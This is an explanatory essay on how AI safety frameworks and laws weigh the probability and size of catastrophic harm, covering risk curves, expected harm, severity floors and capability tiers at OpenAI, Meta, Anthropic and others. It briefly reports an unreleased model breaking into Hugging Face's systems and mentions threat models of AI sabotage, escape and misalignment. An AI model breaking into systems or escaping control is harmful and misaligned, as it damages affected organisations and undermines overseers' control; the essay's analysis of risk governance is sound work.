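# How AI Safety Frameworks Combine the Probability and Size of Catastrophic Harm

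## Probability, severity and the distribution of harm

In a safety framework, an AI developer explains how it assesses severe risks from its models and when it accepts them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its first in September 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that twelve companies had one by December 2025. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Publishing a framework was voluntary at first, but Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have started to require it.

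Every framework leads to a yes-or-no decision about whether to release a model or continue training it. The harms that bear on this decision differ enormously in size. The same model might help a gang shut down a hospital's computers, killing a few dozen people, and help a better-equipped group make a pathogen that kills millions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses each threat separately, gives an overall assessment of risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The commitment to an overall assessment is a single sentence, which gives no method for combining the separate threats.

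### Risk as a list of scenarios

Engineers have worked on that step for decades, mostly with nuclear reactors in mind. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke risk down into three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An analyst who answers them ends up with a list in which every line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. Risk, on their definition, is the whole list:

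R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

A risk described without its probabilities is a hazard, a source of danger with no indication of how often it causes damage. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, arguing that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. A high score on a test of laboratory knowledge, for example, is an input to a risk estimate, which also has to cover who would misuse the model, against what target and by what route.

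The running example is an AI system that in one year has a 1% chance of causing 100 deaths, a 0.1% chance of causing 10,000 and a 0.001% chance of causing 100 million. At most one of these outcomes can happen in the year. The figures are invented for easy arithmetic and do not describe a real model.

| Deaths | Chance in one year | Chance of at least this many deaths | Contribution to expected deaths |
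|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.101% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.101% | 10 |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **1.101%** | | **1,011** |

The first two columns, together with the remaining 98.899% chance that nobody dies, make up the *harm distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible harm size over a stated period.

The third column is the *exceedance curve*. Write X for the number of deaths in the year. For each harm size x, the curve gives the probability of a harm at least that large:

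S(x) = P(X ≥ x) = the sum of pᵢ over all scenarios with xᵢ ≥ x

Kaplan and Garrick sort the scenarios from least to most harmful, then add up the probabilities starting with the most harmful. Here, the probability of 100 million deaths is 0.001%. Adding the 0.1% for the next scenario gives a 0.101% chance of 10,000 or more deaths, and adding the last 1% gives a 1.101% chance of 100 or more. Plotted on a graph, these totals form a staircase. Kaplan and Garrick regard it as a rough version of a smooth curve, because each scenario is really a category. "Pandemic", for example, covers outbreaks of every size. When the harm is deaths, engineers call the graph an F-N curve and usually draw both axes on logarithmic scales, the only practical way to fit 100 deaths and 100 million on one page.

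The fourth column leads to the *expected harm*, the sum over all outcomes of probability times harm size:

E[X] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ = 0.01 × 100 + 0.001 × 10,000 + 0.00001 × 100,000,000 = 1 + 10 + 1,000 = 1,011 deaths a year

The two columns contain the same information, arranged differently. Expected harm equals the area under the exceedance curve, as *Risk Curve*, a page from the Dutch university TU Delft's engineering textbook, explains. In the example, the curve has one step 100 deaths wide at a height of 1.101%, one 9,900 wide at 0.101% and one 99,990,000 wide at 0.001%. The areas under these steps are 1.101, 9.999 and 999.9, which again add up to 1,011. TU Delft's own example has one accident with 10 deaths and a yearly probability of 1 in 100, and another with 100 deaths and a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, so each contributes 0.1 deaths a year. The AI example is deliberately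 less balanced. Its harm sizes grow much faster than its probabilities shrink, so an event with a chance of 1 in 100,000 supplies almost 99% of the total.

Expected harm is one of many *risk measures*, which are rules that turn a harm distribution X into a single number ρ(X). Kaplan and Garrick mention a general way to build one, which is to assign each harm size x a weight U(x) and take the probability-weighted average, p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + … + pₙU(xₙ). Setting U(x) = x gives expected harm, while a U that grows faster than x gives more weight to large disasters. Banks and insurers have built other risk measures, such as value at risk and expected shortfall, that focus on the worst outcomes in the distribution.

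### Three summaries of the same table

People who talk about "the risk" of a system often mean one of three numbers. Paté-Cornell (2025) notes that the word can mean the probability that a system fails in a given time frame. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified horizon. Others mean the worst that could happen. All three appear among the eleven formal definitions from the social sciences that TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* reproduces. In the running example, the three numbers are 1.101%, 1,011 deaths and 100 million deaths.

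They react very differently when the system changes:

| Change to the system | Chance of any disaster | Expected deaths a year | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.101% | 1,011 | 100 million |
| Halve the chance of 100 deaths | 0.601% | 1,010.5 | 100 million |
| Halve the chance of 100 million deaths | 1.1005% | 511 | 100 million |
| Rule out 100 million deaths | 1.1% | 11 | 10,000 |

A safety team trying to make disasters rarer would start with the 100-death accident, which would nearly halve the frequency of disasters but hardly change expected deaths. A team trying to reduce expected deaths would instead put all its effort into the 100-million-death catastrophe, with no visible effect on how often disasters occur. The worst-case death toll would stay the same unless the catastrophe were eliminated altogether.

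Each number also has a limitation. The chance of any disaster treats one that kills 100 people the same as one that kills 100 million. Expected deaths in the running example are 1,011 a year, but no year has that toll, and in 98.899% of years nobody dies. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* defines the worst case as the physically possible scenario with the highest consequence, whatever its likelihood. Taken strictly, that definition would admit outcomes beyond 100 million deaths for many AI systems, and the worst case would soon be useless for comparing them. The book also lists a milder alternative, the "worst credible" scenario, which has to be plausible. Using it requires a decision about how improbable an event may be and still count. If the cut-off is 1 in 10,000 a year, the worst case in the running example drops from 100 million deaths to 10,000.

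Kaplan and Garrick object to reducing risk to a single number. They call the slogan "risk is probability times consequence" misleading and prefer "probability *and* consequence". Multiplication treats a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100 million deaths as equal to the certain loss of 1,000 people every year, and they think the two are obviously different. The formula they objected to is still used, and is sometimes credited to them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) multiply the probability that an AI agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breach, and cite Kaplan and Garrick for this "classical" formula. But Rabanser and colleagues also worry that a single number can mislead. They keep their safety score out of the overall reliability score because, they argue, an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes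 a catastrophe in the other 1%.

Keeping the whole curve does not always show which of two systems is riskier, because their curves can cross. Compare the running example with a second invented system that has a 5% chance of causing 100 deaths and no chance of anything worse. The second system's curve is higher at 100 deaths (5% against 1.101%) but lower at 10,000 and beyond (zero against 0.101% at 10,000). If one curve were lower at every harm size, any sensible risk measure would rate that system safer, so the choice of measure matters only when the curves cross, as they do here.

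Kaplan and Garrick admit that a weighting function U makes any two risks comparable, but with "a great loss of information". They would rather show the decision maker both risk curves and ask whether the better design is worth its extra cost. They argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that a rational person accepts one only for the benefits that come with it, and only if no other option offers a better mix of cost, benefit and risk. This is a fair account of how a decision should be made, and Anthropic's promise to weigh risks against benefits is similar. However, the approach still involves weighting, because anyone who chooses between two crossing curves trades a frequent small harm against a rare large one, even without writing down the rate of exchange.

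### Where the probabilities come from

No one can run the world 100,000 times to check the bottom row of the table. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a *frequency*, which is the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, from a *probability*, which is a degree of belief given the evidence. They answer the complaint that there is too little data for probabilities by saying that in such a case "there is nothing else one can do but use probability".

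Their fuller definition of risk uses both ideas. The analyst is uncertain how frequent each scenario is and assigns probabilities to the possible frequencies, which turns the single exceedance curve into a family of curves. Suppose experts find it equally likely that the true yearly frequency of the 100-million-death catastrophe is 0.0001% or 0.0019%. The average is still 0.001% and expected harm is still 1,011 deaths a year, but the experts consider 111 and 1,911 expected deaths equally likely. A developer who publishes only the average conceals how much researchers could learn from another year of work.

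A list of scenarios is also never complete. Critics made this point against the *Reactor Safety Study*, the American government's 1975 analysis of nuclear accidents, and Kaplan and Garrick accept it. They add a category called "other" for the unlisted scenarios and give it a probability like the rest. To estimate that probability, they use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The evidence here is that no scenario in the category has happened yet.

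This evidence is weak for very large harms. If an unforeseen catastrophe had a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten years without one would still be 99% likely, and at 1 in a million they would be 99.999% likely. A decade without disaster therefore barely helps distinguish the two frequencies, though the difference has a large effect on expected deaths. Even at 1 in a million, an "other" line with a billion deaths would add 1,000 expected deaths a year to the running example, almost doubling the total, while raising the chance of any disaster only from 1.101% to 1.1011%.

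### Period, scope and baseline

A figure such as "1,011 expected deaths" is meaningless without a time period. If the yearly chances stay the same and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a decade is about 10.5%, and expected deaths over the decade total 10,110. The period can refer either to the time the model is in use or to the time in which the harm may occur. These are nearly the same for ordinary accidents, but one threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage and so irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. A table that counts only the current year's deaths would show zero for such sabotage.

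Expected harm adds up across developers much as it does over time. Ten developers, each with a system like the one in the example and with independent risks, would together produce the same 10,110 expected deaths, but in a single year. Each could meet a limit that the industry as a whole exceeds tenfold. Anthropic gives this as a reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk of its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The present version separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Its Risk Reports have a developer-wide scope, covering the models it has released and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports.

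The baseline is the most contentious of the three. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), mature safety-critical industries distinguish *inherent* risk, before any safeguards, from *residual* risk, which remains after them. Both are absolute measures that count all the harm. AI developers increasingly use *marginal* or added risk, the difference from a chosen baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to estimate it. The analyst first uses historical base rates, case studies and expert advice to estimate how likely each step of an attack is without a language model, then estimates how much the model adds. If criminals had a 0.9% chance of causing 100 deaths without an AI system, and the system raises that chance to 1%, the added risk is 0.1 percentage points. Scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system have no such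 baseline, so all of their risk counts as added risk.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, favours measuring the risk AI adds wherever it worsens an existing danger, provided developers state that increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people. Choosing a baseline is harder. According to METR, OpenAI's threshold for help with known biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines are fixed, but one based on the models already on the market shifts with each release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that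 such a baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. After twenty releases, each 5% riskier than the one before, the risk would be 2.65 times its starting level.

Comparing each system with those of competitors can leave risk entirely uncounted. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous systems and an attacker needs only one of them. Each developer takes the other's system as given and correctly reports that its own adds no risk, although the two together account for all 1,011 expected deaths. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung see a related danger in taking competitors' *future* systems into account, since every company could then behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to. However, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts it, a model that merely repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere adds little, and withholding it would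 save few lives. This holds for one developer's decision at a given time, but it does not show that the total risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's policy commits the company to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and to acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small compared with other developers'. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how that comparison affected its decision. If its small share is a major reason for going ahead, the report needs approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, as well as from the chief executive, whose approval is otherwise enough.

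## Severity floors and capability tiers in developers' frameworks

Most AI developers decide how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, work out how a model could help cause one that large, and test whether the model is capable enough. They never write down a harm distribution. OpenAI explains this procedure at length, and its treatment of biological weapons is a convenient example of all three steps.

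### From a floor to a release decision

The procedure starts with a *severity floor*, a fixed harm size below which an outcome does not count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets it at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers many smaller harms, and that it set the floor high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had the same economic threshold but a vaguer one for deaths and injuries, referring only to severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals".

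OpenAI then looks for pathways, meaning kinds of ability that could lead to a harm above the floor. Each pathway must meet five criteria. There must be an identifiable causal path to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for it. The harm must also be severe, be something nobody could achieve with the tools available in about 2021, and either happen at once or be impossible to remedy once it has begun. Three areas currently meet all five criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research.

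The frameworks then use *capability tiers* in place of probabilities. OpenAI has two tiers in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. Neither definition includes the chance that someone will attempt an attack.

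Each tier has its own safeguards. OpenAI requires security controls and protections against misuse before it releases a High model. Critical models need safeguards even during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards when it published the framework, and it committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had.

In the last step, OpenAI considers how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place, and releases the model only if they "sufficiently minimize" that risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. This is the first step that explicitly considers likelihood, and OpenAI does not define "sufficiently" with a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards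 but calls the High standard "super vague", because readers cannot tell how much assurance would be enough.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* arranges the same steps a little differently. It starts with a set of catastrophic outcomes in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control. In workshops, experts describe *threat scenarios* that could produce each outcome, distinguishing state from non-state attackers and skilled from unskilled ones. Meta then asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to any of these scenarios and rates the model critical, high, or moderate or lower. It does this before adding any safeguards, then repeats the analysis with them in place to find the residual risk. Meta's test is closer to a probability than OpenAI's because it concerns how much a model helps a particular attacker carry out a particular plan. But "substantially" is a matter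 of judgement too, and an attack can become much easier while remaining very unlikely.

### Why OpenAI has two floors

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a much lower floor. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. If the older floor's "thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, that floor is 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money.

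California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets lower thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also have one of a few causes, such as the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The Act excludes risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from other sources, so its definition includes its own baseline.

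OpenAI could choose the severity floor for its own policy but not for its legal duties. When it released a newer document for regulators, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The newer document is OpenAI's official framework under the Californian Act and the public summary of the framework that the European Union's code of practice requires. OpenAI notes in it that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

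OpenAI's sentence does not match the Act exactly, because it mentions only fatalities and the Act also counts serious injuries. A chemical release that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would exceed California's floor but not the number in OpenAI's sentence. The difference probably matters little in practice, because OpenAI also says its term "systemic risk" covers everything the Act calls catastrophic.

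### Floors elsewhere

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set its floor at the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damages. The floor for deaths was higher than California's until amendments in 2026 brought the two definitions into line.

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, without specifying a death toll. Developers can show compliance by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which makes capability tiers close to compulsory. Signatories must define measurable tiers for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must base the tiers on what a model can do, though they may add its tendencies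 or estimates of risk, and they must include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

Other developers mostly describe severe harm in words. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could add to expected harm at "severe scale", but it does not define that phrase with a number. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) rates dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) sets one critical threshold for each area. For weapons of mass destruction, a model crosses the threshold if it can give a non-expert enough interactive instruction to produce and use such a weapon reliably.

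xAI, the company behind the Grok models, did use numbers. Its draft framework of February 2025 called for stronger safeguards against requests that carried a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The version of August 2025 added a test for release, which is that the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions put to it. That is a probability, but of a safeguard failing on one question. Someone who may ask the same thing in fifty different ways faces much better odds.

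| Document | Severity floor | Tiers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | High and Critical |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, single incident | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2 | Named catastrophic outcomes in three areas | Moderate or lower, high, critical |
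| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe scale", in words | Critical capability levels |
| xAI, draft of February 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion | Stronger safeguards for dangerous requests |
| Microsoft, 2025 | In words | Low, medium, high, critical |
| Amazon, 2025 | In words | One critical threshold per area |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion, single incident | Developer sets its own thresholds |
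| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | Developer sets its own thresholds |
| EU code of practice | In words | Measurable tiers based on capabilities |

### What a floor counts

Suppose a developer did have a full harm distribution and applied a floor of f deaths to it. The natural risk measure would be the chance of reaching the floor:

ρ(X) = P(X ≥ f)

The probability of harm at or above the floor is one point on the exceedance curve. It is also a special case of Kaplan and Garrick's weighted average, where the weight U(x) is 0 for harms below the floor and 1 for harms at or above it.

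In the running example, a floor of 50 deaths includes all three scenarios and gives a probability of 1.101%. A floor of 1,000 excludes the 100-death accident and gives 0.101%, which makes the same system look about eleven times safer. The result changes only when the floor passes a scenario's death toll, so any floor from 101 to 10,000 deaths gives the same probability.

With either floor, 100 million deaths count no more than 10,000. If new evidence showed that the worst scenario would kill 20,000 people instead of 100 million, expected deaths would fall from 1,011 a year to 11.2, and both of the floor-based figures would stay exactly where they were. The effect on a safety team's priorities can be large:

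| Change to the system | Chance of 50 or more deaths | Chance of 1,000 or more deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.101% | 0.101% | 1,011 |
| Halve the chance of 100 deaths | 0.601% | 0.101% | 1,010.5 |
| Halve the chance of 10,000 deaths | 1.051% | 0.051% | 1,006 |
| Rule out 100 million deaths | 1.1% | 0.1% | 11 |

A team trying to lower the chance of passing the 1,000-death floor would work on the 10,000-death scenario, because that could halve the chance and save an average of five lives a year. Eliminating the risk of the 100-million-death catastrophe would save an average of 1,000 lives a year but lower the chance of passing the floor by only about 1%.

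OpenAI says it sets a high floor so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. The floor does this by excluding smaller harms, which is sensible if a safety team would otherwise spend its time on common accidents. However, it does not rank the remaining harms, which can differ in size by a factor of a million.

### Single incidents

California's floor applies to one incident at a time, and so does the one in OpenAI's newer framework. Suppose one model contributes to 300 separate attacks in a year, each of which kills 30 people, and another contributes to a single attack that kills 51. Only the second model reaches the floor, even though the first contributed to attacks that killed 9,000 people in total. Measured by expected harm, the first model is about 176 times worse.

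One reason to single out large events is that an attack that kills thousands can overwhelm hospitals, while the same number of deaths spread over a year and a continent would not. Legislators may also feel that existing criminal and product law can deal with smaller cases. It is also easier to establish what a model contributed to one identifiable event than to a rise in national statistics.

Cybercrime fits this wording badly. OpenAI associates its High tier in cybersecurity with the danger that a model could automate existing kinds of attack and so greatly increase their volume. If criminals used a model to attack 4,000 companies and caused $1 million in damage to each, the total would be $4 billion. Whether that passes the $1 billion floor depends on what counts as an incident. Four thousand unrelated break-ins would not pass it, but if one group carried out all the attacks by exploiting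 one flaw in widely used software, they might well count as a single incident and pass the floor.

The *Preparedness Framework* does not require a harm to come from a single incident, but its requirement that the harm be immediate or irremediable has some of the same effect. A slow rise in fraud, for example, would be unlikely to meet that requirement, because the authorities could respond as the losses built up.

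### The exchange rate between deaths and dollars

A framework with one floor for deaths and another for money treats harms at the two floors as equally serious. California's floors of 50 deaths and $1 billion imply a value of $20 million a death, and those in xAI's draft implied $10 million. The lowest readings of the *Preparedness Framework*, 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, imply $100 million a death, but its wording is loose enough to allow anything from about $22 million (9,000 deaths and $200 billion) to $450 million (2,000 deaths and $900 billion).

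Each floor works as a separate trigger, and legislators may have picked two round numbers that sounded disastrous, so it would be unfair to read the rates between them as opinions on the value of a life. Even if nobody intended it, the rate still affects which harms a framework covers. A low dollar floor brings in many cyberattacks that kill nobody, while a high one leaves cybersecurity in the framework mainly because of attacks on targets such as military and industrial systems.

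Separate triggers also don't account for harms in combination. An attack that killed 49 people and destroyed $990 million of property would meet neither part of California's definition. A rule that added the two harms, each as a fraction of its floor, would score the attack at 0.98 + 0.99 = 1.97, nearly twice the required score of 1. The Act also counts serious injuries the same as deaths, so an attack that broke the backs of 51 people would meet the definition, while one that killed 50 would not.

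### How tiers bring severity back

Capability tiers partly make up for the severity floor's failure to treat millions of deaths as worse than thousands. In biology, OpenAI links its High tier to a significant rise in the likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks with known agents. It links its Critical tier to the spread of the ability to create a new agent as severe as those that US health authorities class as most dangerous, which could cause millions of deaths. In the running example's table, a High model raises the probability in an existing row, whereas a Critical model adds a new row at the bottom. OpenAI would only hold back the release of a High model, but it would stop development of a Critical one.

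Two tiers are too coarse to show how much more likely an attack with a known agent would have to become before it was as bad as a small chance of an attack with a new one. OpenAI also prioritises biological over chemical tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and it uses the biological results for the whole category. This is a reasonable use of limited testing time, but the main indicator could miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry.

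Some tiers don't specify a size of harm. In AI research, OpenAI rates a model High if, compared with 2024, its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It rates a model Critical if the model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. These definitions are unusually concrete. OpenAI's concern is that new capabilities would arrive faster than its staff could oversee them, and nobody has a good way to convert that into a number of deaths.

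Floors and tiers are less closely linked than the order of the steps suggests. Tiers 2 and 3 for biology in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word, so OpenAI uses the same thresholds with a floor of 50 deaths as with a floor of thousands. If it had derived the tiers from the floor, a floor at least 40 times lower should have produced a stricter tier somewhere, such as one for a model that could help a novice kill 60 people but not 6,000. A possible defence is that "known biological or chemical threats" already includes weapons of both sizes. Even so, the floor seems mainly to determine which subjects a developer studies. The tiers then depend on what its experts find alarming and know how to test.

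### The case for testing capabilities

The strongest reason for tiers is that a developer can test a model's capabilities before release, for example by asking it to break into a protected computer system or correct a failed laboratory procedure. The developer cannot observe how many people will try to start an epidemic next year. OpenAI notes that experience with earlier releases is valuable for existing risks, but that new risks may require significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

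OpenAI says it now releases better models more often, and it also wants tests fast enough to keep up. Its newer framework describes a set of automated evaluations with performance levels fixed in advance. A result below the level can help rule out that a model has reached the next tier. A result above it doesn't prove that the model has reached that tier, so OpenAI then turns to expert testers and more expensive outside evaluations before making what it calls a holistic judgement. Fixing the levels beforehand makes an inconvenient score harder to explain away, which is an advantage over having the same staff estimate a probability under pressure to release.

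OpenAI leans towards caution when the evidence is unclear. It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. These practices add a safety margin to its estimates of capability. Adding a similar margin to estimates of risk would require some idea of how much more dangerous the next tier is.

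Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung reach a middle position in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They regard limits on risk itself as more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that developers first decide how much risk is tolerable, use this to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for actual decisions. It is good advice, and most developers have so far followed only the last part of it. (Anthropic has moved furthest towards arguing about expected harm directly.)

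The same capability can carry very different risks depending on who has access to it. Suppose one user in ten million would attempt an attack with a model's help in a given year, and 1% of attempts would succeed. With 100 million users, that would mean ten attempts and an average of 0.1 successful attacks a year. With 10,000 carefully chosen users, the average would be 0.00001, even if they were as likely as the public to attempt an attack. The model is in the same tier in both cases, but the risk differs by a factor of 10,000. Developers do consider access when they choose safeguards, but a reader who knows only the tier cannot tell which case applies.

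A second drawback comes from requiring that capabilities be measurable. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons for further research, outside its fully tracked categories. It partly explains this in its newer framework, where it says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting and that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. The need for materials and equipment makes an attack less probable, which is a good reason to worry less, but the limits on what OpenAI can test have no bearing on how dangerous a model is. Meta keeps a similar list of outcomes that might be catastrophic but that it cannot yet measure rigorously. OpenAI also says that it is still at an early stage in estimating the probability and severity of harm from manipulation, although it makes these estimates for its other legally required categories.

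OpenAI says it considers "the scale and probability of harm" when it judges residual risk. It does not explain how it combines them or what result would be too high, so an outsider could not repeat the calculation.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, and how they govern the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%, so much of the shortfall was in areas where no company did well. One of the most widespread failings was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance. The scores compare what companies put in writing with practice in other industries. A company with a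 vague document may still make careful decisions, but others would need a written risk tolerance to check whether it does.

### Astra and the promised rewrite

In 2026 a model reached OpenAI's upper tier, Critical, for the first time. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction.

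The classification had practical effects. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI had by then paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and stopped a significant number of Astra and cyber-related projects until they met a tougher security standard. These steps were partly a response to a separate event, in which another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Still, the episode is good evidence that tiers are useful in practice, because OpenAI could act on a test of what Astra could do without first settling how likely a catastrophic cyberattack was or how many people it would kill.

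Axios also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November 2026, so the April 2025 floor and tiers remain in place.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers write structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before continuing certain advanced training runs. OpenAI models these on the *safety cases* used in aviation and nuclear power, admits that it cannot yet match their rigour, and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations, and incident investigation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each stage from research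 to public release, where staff ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. Considering access is an improvement on using the capability tier alone, as the user arithmetic above illustrates. A safety case could also state the probability and size of any remaining harms, but OpenAI has not said that its own will.

OpenAI's latest proposal for the industry also bases its thresholds on capability. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of shared thresholds. OpenAI suggests defining these thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to compare between companies but indicates very little about harm, since two models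 that predict text equally well may differ greatly in their ability to do laboratory work or attack computer networks.

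## Expected harm in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic also started with capability tiers: from 2023 until early 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached certain levels of ability. One of those levels, a threshold for automating AI research, became hard to use, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Any model that crossed it needed a written case that the company had dealt with *misalignment*, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, but it published a risk assessment for the model anyway, because such judgements were becoming harder to make with confidence and were more subjective than it liked.

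Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy made such assessments routine. Anthropic says its new Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". It updated the policy three more times by the end of May. One update clarified the threshold for AI research, another allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of the reports, and the last revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. By August the policy was at version 3.4.

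Anthropic states its standard of acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the policy's basic principle as flexibility combined with a "strong argument", and notes that Anthropic can change the contents at any time. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are more specific, but they use words such as "significantly" and "likely" instead of a numerical tolerance. For models that could automate AI research, they ask that neither users nor people who steal a model should pose a significantly greater risk of catastrophic harm. They also ask developers to avoid training models that have dangerous goals or are likely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

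In August, Anthropic concluded that the benefits of its continued AI development outweigh the risks. The benefits it lists include delaying the wide release of a powerful model, supporting safety legislation and publishing information about risk. These may well be real, but Anthropic does not express them in a unit that readers could compare with expected deaths.

### The misalignment formula

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally. The report's most formal estimate concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to a powerful organisation's systems uses that access in ways that raise the risk of serious harm later.

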